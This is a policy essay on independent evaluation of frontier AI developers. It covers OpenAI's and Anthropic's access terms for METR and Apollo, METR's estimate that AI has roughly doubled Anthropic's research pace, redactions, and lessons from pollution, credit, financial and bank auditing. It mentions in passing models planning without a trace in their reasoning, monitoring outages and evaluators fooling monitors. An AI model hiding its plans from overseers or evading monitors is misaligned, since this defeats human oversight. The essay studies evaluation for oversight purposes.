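The last claim supports the two before it, because a clean record in tests and internal use is much less reassuring if a model can plan something without leaving a trace in its reasoning.

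For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo access to selected released and unreleased models, including checkpoints (copies saved during training). It will also share relevant training data, records of interventions, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

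Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a week during training. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines and hasn't shared those records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

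This rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip. But it gives OpenAI a say over the kind of information least likely to appear in a document.

METR will have more freedom than Apollo in one respect, because it can set its own priorities within the training run. It will be able to query checkpoints from the run and read records of the model's behaviour during training and testing. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the work will be "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October. Starting with the largest run is reasonable, because new and dangerous abilities seem most likely to appear there, but it means METR won't see what happened in the smaller runs.

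### Approved contacts and no Slack

AI safety researchers quickly objected that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four has access to OpenAI's Slack, where staff message one another. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

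OpenAI has approved a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore couldn't discuss a worry about a model with Apollo without the company learning who raised it. METR proposed private interviews to let employees raise such worries in confidence. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it often approves each member of an assessor's team.

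(The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which it discloses. Its account of the terms comes mostly from what OpenAI and the assessors announced, so the lawsuit gives little reason to doubt it. Its complaint that OpenAI calls the assessments "collaborations" is weaker, because an evaluator can collaborate over access and still reach its own conclusion.)

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can use an existing process to get statements about things they learn informally. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but a weaker reason to keep a list of approved contacts, because METR had published its proposals a month earlier and Anthropic was already letting its staff talk to METR much more freely.

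The programme is still much better than what evaluators had in the summer. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. They were given two days on site, then invited back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. In four months, Apollo's staff should be able to read much more themselves.

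In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken its information rules, which gave their colleagues another reason to be careful with outsiders. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, say they were dismissed because of their contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so talking to them was part of his job.

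By OpenAI's account, a list of approved contacts could protect employees by making clear what is allowed. Balesni and Korbak think the list serves as a warning to everyone else to keep quiet. Korbak also thinks Altman's promise was "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves individual team members |
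| Who pays? | METR takes no fee but uses free tokens | METR takes no fee; Apollo generally asks for the market rate |
| Who controls access? | Anthropic, which shares broadly and lists exceptions | OpenAI, which shares what it thinks each assessment needs |
| Who controls publication? | METR, apart from redactions in predefined categories | The assessors, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
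| Who can act on the result? | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The most important difference, shown in the third row, is that METR's team at Anthropic can come across a problem while looking for something else, whereas an assessor at OpenAI mostly has to know what to ask for. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme, since nobody forced the company to set it up, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. Both companies still choose which evaluators to let in, and those evaluators can only report what they find.

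### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

METR had already spent months examining Anthropic under an earlier, separate agreement, and it published two reports from that work on 5 November. The longer one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, which then help build the next ones even faster, and safety testing may not keep up.

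The work lasted about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to METR's description, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, and records of how much code its teams had written. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

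METR's clearest number comes from an index that combines Anthropic's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

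Nobody could have made this estimate properly from outside. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the scores include three internal models better than any the public has seen. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise continued at the old pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included. This is the best example so far of embedded or similar access changing a conclusion rather than just adding detail to it.

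METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI in research. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without this help. METR is much less sure what caused the speed-up in late 2025, when other factors probably played a large part.

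Employees' own estimates are far higher. Those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes partly from informal Slack polls. METR had criticised Anthropic's use of a similar survey in May, because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that people judge such productivity gains badly.

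Still, a 12-fold gain and a doubled pace could both be true. Suppose that AI makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is then:

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/12)

This equals 2 when s is about 55%. Anthropic's staff could be right about the tasks they hand to AI, and the remaining 45% of the work could still limit the company's pace. If AI took over more of that 45%, the pace could rise quickly.

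METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop this over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power for experiments, and found no convincing evidence of significant ones. But METR isn't confident in this part, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic employees who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. They were probably the best people to ask, but METR's understanding of the evidence partly depended on them.

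METR's list of limitations, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also includes the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, the starting point for the comparison, was unusually slow. Some of the apparent acceleration would then be a return to normal.

### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

METR's second publication tested one of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that its models would automate AI research. Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached its threshold, which is roughly two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez explains that by the time they do, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

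METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic calls this an early-warning threshold, so models can cross it before the risk is high. METR wrote elsewhere that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

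After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Part of the difference may be timing, because METR's review concerned the models of July and Cotra was writing in November. The rest is due to how people compare a wide range of estimates with a vague threshold, since an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above a doubling. The rates may also not be directly comparable, because version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy defined two years of progress by the pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past.

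"Plausible" therefore seems a fair verdict on July, though an awkward one for Anthropic. METR had found in May that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same risk. An outside evaluator with access to private material has thus twice in one year thought Anthropic was overconfident about this risk.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

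Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for the redactions. He said the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic was right to make them. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a report from Anthropic "in the coming weeks" on how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its policy.

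McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he was defending the removal of evidence about an assessment he is partly responsible for. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it an obvious reason to protect its secrets. Investors may have welcomed a report that its models are improving twice as fast, even without the details.

Another review shows that a company's formal powers don't reveal how much it will cut. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a different chapter for METR in October under older terms. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it altogether, and it removed nothing. But they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal. (The chapter also contains a review by Claude, which must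 be the least independent evaluator Anthropic could have found.)

Anthropic's terms for the embedded METR team are better, but they might not have prevented the cuts to evidence in the November report. Anthropic has described information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. If those subjects fall within the predefined categories, Anthropic could make many of the same cuts. The main improvement would be that METR could say which cuts it thought unjustified.

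### Should evaluators publish their evidence?

METR thinks its November report falls short of what it calls transparency of evidence. Readers can't assess the evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere and reach their own conclusions. This matters more than usual because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about some of it.

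A simple calculation shows what readers lose. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled. They trust METR to announce a doubling 80% of the time if it has happened, and only 20% of the time if it hasn't. After reading METR's conclusion, they should raise their estimate to:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

A more suspicious reader might put those figures at 60% and 40%, perhaps because METR needs companies' cooperation, and should then end up at only 39%. The two readers disagree about the danger only because they disagree about how reliable METR is, and METR can't change this by stating its conclusion more firmly. Evidence that both could examine would bring their estimates closer together.

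The argument for publishing evidence is weakest when others could use the evidence as instructions. If Anthropic has found a much more efficient way to train models, describing it would help every other developer, including careless ones. McCandlish's second reason is a good one in that case. Security raises a similar problem, because an evaluator who explains exactly how they fooled a company's monitoring system may help an attacker do the same, and the explanation could end up in the next model's training data.

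But much of the evidence an evaluator needs could be published without revealing a company's methods. A report could state how much training efficiency had improved without saying which methods improved it, or how many of 15 interviewees thought AI would soon work without human help. Even these figures can help a rival decide where to invest, because they show what is possible, so Anthropic has some reason to be cautious about them. Calling them confidential is still not enough to justify withholding them, particularly when they bear on whether the company has crossed its own threshold.

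Commercial and safety reasons for secrecy are also hard to separate when the same company weighs them. Anthropic may sincerely believe that a redaction protects the world, but it usually protects Anthropic's lead as well. A second evaluator, under the same confidentiality agreement, could read the full 100 pages and publish its own view of whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic would give up very little secrecy by allowing this. Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the full report.

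A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents that no evaluator's contract covers, but lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Most trade secrets in AI also lose their value quickly. A training method that gave Anthropic an advantage in 2026 will probably be common knowledge a few years later. Anthropic could agree now to release the redacted evidence after a fixed period, except anything that would still help an attacker. In the meantime, METR could publish a cryptographic hash of its full report, just as evaluators could do for secret test items.

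## What has kept auditors honest in other industries?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which evaluators to let in, and can stop inviting them. Companies in many other industries also choose and pay the people who check them, and some have tried to reduce this conflict of interest. The best evidence on what works comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors became much more truthful once the plants they inspected no longer hired them and somebody re-checked their work. The evidence from credit ratings, financial audit and bank supervision is weaker, but those fields are more like AI evaluation because they depend heavily on judgement.

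### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and reported to the state's pollution board. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

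*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Hardly anyone believed the audit results, and the pollution control board considered the reports useless for enforcement.

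The researchers and the board tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants in two industrial regions. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
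- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

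| Who took the reading | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's auditor | 73% | 39% |
| The re-checkers | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated the share of readings within the limit by about 29 percentage points. The new system cut this overstatement by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors' readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

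Part of the gap may have been real, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, much as European carmakers could prepare for a known laboratory test. But this doesn't explain the clustering very well, and it can't easily account for the difference between the two systems, since plants under both had advance notice.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest audits reduced pollution mainly where the board was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

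(The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.)

### Which part of the reform worked?

The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, so the trial tested them as a package and can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would have failed alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher pay and carried on as before. With re-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business.

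Several audit firms in the trial worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the new scheme, or from firms becoming more honest because they had more money.

The evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the re-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, exactly when the bonus began. The bonus probably helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also reported more accurately on plants under the old system if one of their clients had recently been re-checked, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

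The bonus alone can't explain why auditors reported more honestly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees. An auditor who invented every reading would have saved that sum and lost at most 17,500 in pay, so on these figures cheating would still have been profitable. Auditors had also begun reporting more pollution in the first season, when there was no bonus. Fear of losing future work, or their licence, seems likely to explain the rest.

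The old system already rotated auditors and threatened to strike them off, but neither measure kept them honest while plants chose their next auditor and nobody re-checked the readings. If an AI developer offered to change its evaluator every three years but kept the right to choose the next one, it would be copying an arrangement that failed.

### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s the borrower issuing the bond has usually paid. This gives borrowers a reason to prefer an agency that gives generous ratings.

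The two largest rating agencies began charging issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, which allows a useful comparison. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's also began charging them, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The increase was in bonds where Standard & Poor's had more to gain from a generous rating, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

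Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Differences in the agencies' methods alone don't readily explain this pattern.

Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at a single credit rating agency judged collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans and other debts. The surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented ratings team, whose ratings the agency sold, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

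Later reforms mostly left issuers paying for their own ratings. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, which made it harder for an issuer to pay only for the rating it liked. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to companies they rated. The US Senate had also voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate certain complex investments, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea, and regulators did not adopt it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

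AI developers could easily copy upfront payment by paying an evaluator's full fee before seeing any results, whether or not the evaluator published them. This would remove only part of the pressure, because the evaluator could still hope for another contract.

Having investors pay for evaluations is harder to copy in AI. Bond buyers lose money if the borrower defaults, so they have a reason to pay for a harsh rating. Most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm are neither the developer's customers nor its investors, and the investors may prefer a lenient evaluator. Researchers can also check credit ratings against later defaults, but checking AI risk estimates the same way would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen.

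### Financial audit after Enron

Enron was an American energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen's audit business collapsed the following year.

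The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made four main changes to the audits of listed companies:

- Auditors can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years.
- A committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
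- A new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a different group inside the company now makes the choice. They can also keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to rotate audit firms, but Congress didn't adopt the requirement.

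The clearest evidence of improvement concerns the inspections. Some foreign governments refused to let the American board inspect auditors in their countries. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. There were no similar differences before inspections began. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, because countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, but in both cases auditors did better work when somebody could check it.

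The evidence on partner rotation is mixed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China made more corrections to clients' accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Perhaps partners take more care when a colleague is about to see their work. But *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), which used American inspection data, found little sign that audits got worse as a partner's term went on, or better when a new partner arrived.

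The effects of the consulting limits and the audit committees are harder to isolate, because both came at about the same time as the inspections and the Enron scandal.

Inspection seems to carry over to AI better than the other measures. An inspector who reads an evaluator's working papers can tell whether the evaluator ran the tests and whether the evidence supports the conclusion, even if nobody knows the right answer. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" along these lines. A limit on consulting would also be simple to apply, and would immediately raise questions about Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

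Audit committees would probably work less well at an AI developer. Directors have good reason to want honest accounts because fraud by managers can ruin shareholders. But shareholders may benefit from a rushed release if most of the risk falls on other people. A committee that represented only shareholders could be fully independent of the chief executive and still want a lenient evaluator.

Financial auditors also have a protection that AI evaluators mostly lack. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must disclose the change and hire another. Until laws such as the one in Illinois take effect, an AI developer that has a dispute with its evaluator can often operate without one.

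### Examiners who work inside banks

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, according to Infobae. Regulators station these examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do. Clubic reports that Anthropic accepts the comparison isn't perfect.

One difference is legal power. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, must by law carry out a full on-site examination of each large bank at least every 12 months. It can order a bank to stop a practice, and in the worst cases the bank can end up in receivership. METR's researchers can criticise Anthropic in public but can't order it to do anything.

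The OCC also has larger teams than METR. In March 2018 it had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, or 36 per bank on average, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. METR has six people at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that such a small team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. Large banks are much bigger than Anthropic, so adjusting for size would narrow the gap, but his worry is reasonable because the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack had the same problem.

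Even a large team with legal powers can miss things. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reposted a press report on the OCC's doubts about its on-site examiners. The report mentioned the "London whale" affair, in which JPMorgan lost $6 billion on trades, as the kind of problem regulators were trying not to miss.

Examiners may also become too sympathetic to the bank, which is one form of regulatory capture. GAO cites studies suggesting that regulators come to value their relationships with the people they supervise and may avoid decisions that would harm them. METR has described a similar pressure in its own work.

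The OCC's main protection is rotation. The examiner in charge of a large bank has to move to another bank after five years. Team leads have to change positions after ten, but they can satisfy this rule by moving to a different subject at the same bank. GAO found other weaknesses:

- Examiners didn't have to record the internal discussions or conversations with a bank that led to important decisions.
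- They had to delete drafts of key documents.
- The OCC had no policy of checking its records for conflicts of interest when it assigned staff to an examination.
- When the OCC assessed its own risk of capture, it considered only the tone of its press coverage and how often staff rotated.

The OCC accepted one of GAO's nine recommendations, disagreed with five and took no clear position on the other three. GAO had found conditions that make capture easier, but had not shown that banks had captured anyone. Practice may also have improved. After several banks failed in 2023, GAO found that the OCC generally followed its procedures for escalating concerns, which include recording disagreements between examiners and their supervisors.

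Other American regulators also had gaps in their safeguards against capture. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Federal Reserve had not finished its framework for managing risks such as capture. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation let case managers for large banks stay with the same bank for years, while the OCC and the Federal Reserve moved similar staff every five years. The argument for rotation is plausible, but these reviews don't measure whether it improved supervision.

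A five-year limit would also have little effect in AI, since METR has been a separate organisation for only three years. Keeping records is more useful and could start immediately. An embedded team could log every change to a draft that a developer requested, with the reason and the team's response, and show the log to an inspector later. Such a log would make it much easier to assess METR's remarks about the claims it left out of its risk report.

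Regulators have also disagreed about whether examiners should work inside banks. In 2013 the OCC asked current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, among others, to review its work. Their report, OCC (2013), recommended moving examiners into shared offices where practicable. The reviewers thought examiners would exchange more information there, and specialists could work on several banks and compare them. They did not cite capture as a reason for the move.

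In its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014), the OCC agreed to reduce the number of on-site examiners over time. American Banker's *OCC plans to rotate resident examiners at large banks* reported that those who stayed would rotate every five years. In 2017, a new head of the agency dropped the plan to move staff out of the banks, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

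The visiting supervisors wanted examiners to compare banks. Comparing AI developers in the same way would be hard under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, whose embedded team can't share its material even with the rest of METR. Anthropic does have some reason to fear leaks, though. The same American Banker article mentions a former Goldman Sachs employee who admitted illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A reasonable compromise might be to clear a few people to work across several developers.

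### Too few evaluators and no agreed reading

The re-checkers in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Some claims about AI are almost as easy to check. An outsider can check whether a developer ran a test, whether its monitoring was on during a given week, and whether a published score can be reproduced on the same version of the model. They could re-check a random 20% of such claims without much difficulty.

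There is no equivalent reading for whether a model would hide its intentions, or whether AI has doubled the pace of a company's research. Paying evaluators for accuracy could do harm here, because the only available benchmark would be another evaluator's opinion. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous but expects the re-checker to say 5%. If pay depends on how closely the two agree, the evaluator earns more by reporting something near 5%, even if they have noticed a danger that everyone else missed. For these judgements, it would be better to check the evaluator's work and reasoning, as audit inspectors do.

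Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Between 34 and 42 audit firms were working in the Gujarat sample each year. If 40 firms are equally likely to be assigned to a plant, the chance that the plant gets the same firm twice in a row is 2.5%. Suppose that only six organisations can evaluate advanced AI models, but two lack expertise in the relevant danger, one employs people who own shares in the developer, and one is busy with a rival developer. That leaves two, so the chance of drawing the same evaluator next time is 50%, and the evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Choosing between the two at random would at least stop the developer from always picking the more lenient one.

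There are also very few developers, and learning how one of them works takes a long time. A pollution auditor needs about a day per visit, while METR spent 11 weeks on its study of Anthropic's pace. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. This would make sense for AI, although it would give auditors and developers more time to grow close.

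An assigned evaluator would also need the developer's cooperation. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study filed no report in a given year, some because they had closed or claimed to be exempt. Assigning evaluators at random would do little to constrain an AI developer that can lawfully refuse an evaluator or delay the evaluation until the model is released.

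## Which rules and institutions would separate evaluators from developers?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It is the only American state with such a requirement, and developers there will still choose their own auditors. California has begun to set standards for auditors but doesn't make anyone use them. The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement.

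A good arrangement has to prevent developers from learning to satisfy the criteria without becoming safer, and evaluators from withholding what they find. The measures adopted so far partly address the second problem and do less about the first.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised four layers of control:

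- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The outside evaluator has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, weak controls that work as planned could get a clean report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so they will write the criteria for their own audits.

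Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the four promises as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The promises include no deadline, no penalty and no duty to publish. A company could keep them by showing a critical report only to its own directors.

The Accord may still have helped. OpenAI has a programme with four outside assessors, which it linked to the Accord, and the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that have publicly promised to accept outside evaluators will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them is unworkable.

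### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law in July 2026 and requires independent audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

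The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of advanced models. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, legislators clarified who could be an auditor after John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained that the bill would not rule out his next-door neighbour.

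The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Owning shares presumably counts, but it's less clear whether Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools or METR's free use of models would. The Act also has no equivalent of the consulting limits and partner rotation that the United States imposed on financial auditors after Enron, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed will still have a reason to be lenient.

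The Act gives the auditor stronger access than any voluntary agreement, because the auditor has a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. These include the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the Act. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. It is uncertain whether "materials" would include the chance to test a model.

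The auditor has much less control over publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish its own summary and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". It can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Unlike METR under its agreement with Anthropic, the auditor gets no right to dispute a redaction in public, and the developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality.

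State officials can also ask for the report, but the Act entitles them to a redacted copy. Another clause exempts full copies held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes. It would have been much simpler to require developers to hand over the full report.

### A perfect audit of a weak promise

An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which includes following its own framework. The developer still sets the thresholds in that framework and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

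Suppose two developers each have a model that solves 70% of the tasks in the same hacking test. The first has promised stronger safeguards at 50%, and the second at 90%. The first must add safeguards or face a critical audit report, while the second can pass without doing anything. The audit makes both promises more reliable, but it doesn't make the weaker one stricter.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the power to do their jobs. This part of the audit is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, and it could reveal that nobody inside the company takes the framework seriously.

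TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety. This seems exaggerated for much of the audit, because whether a company ran a promised test or reported an incident on time is a matter of fact. The objection is stronger for the standards an auditor should use. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but Brundage and colleagues write that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing advanced AI.

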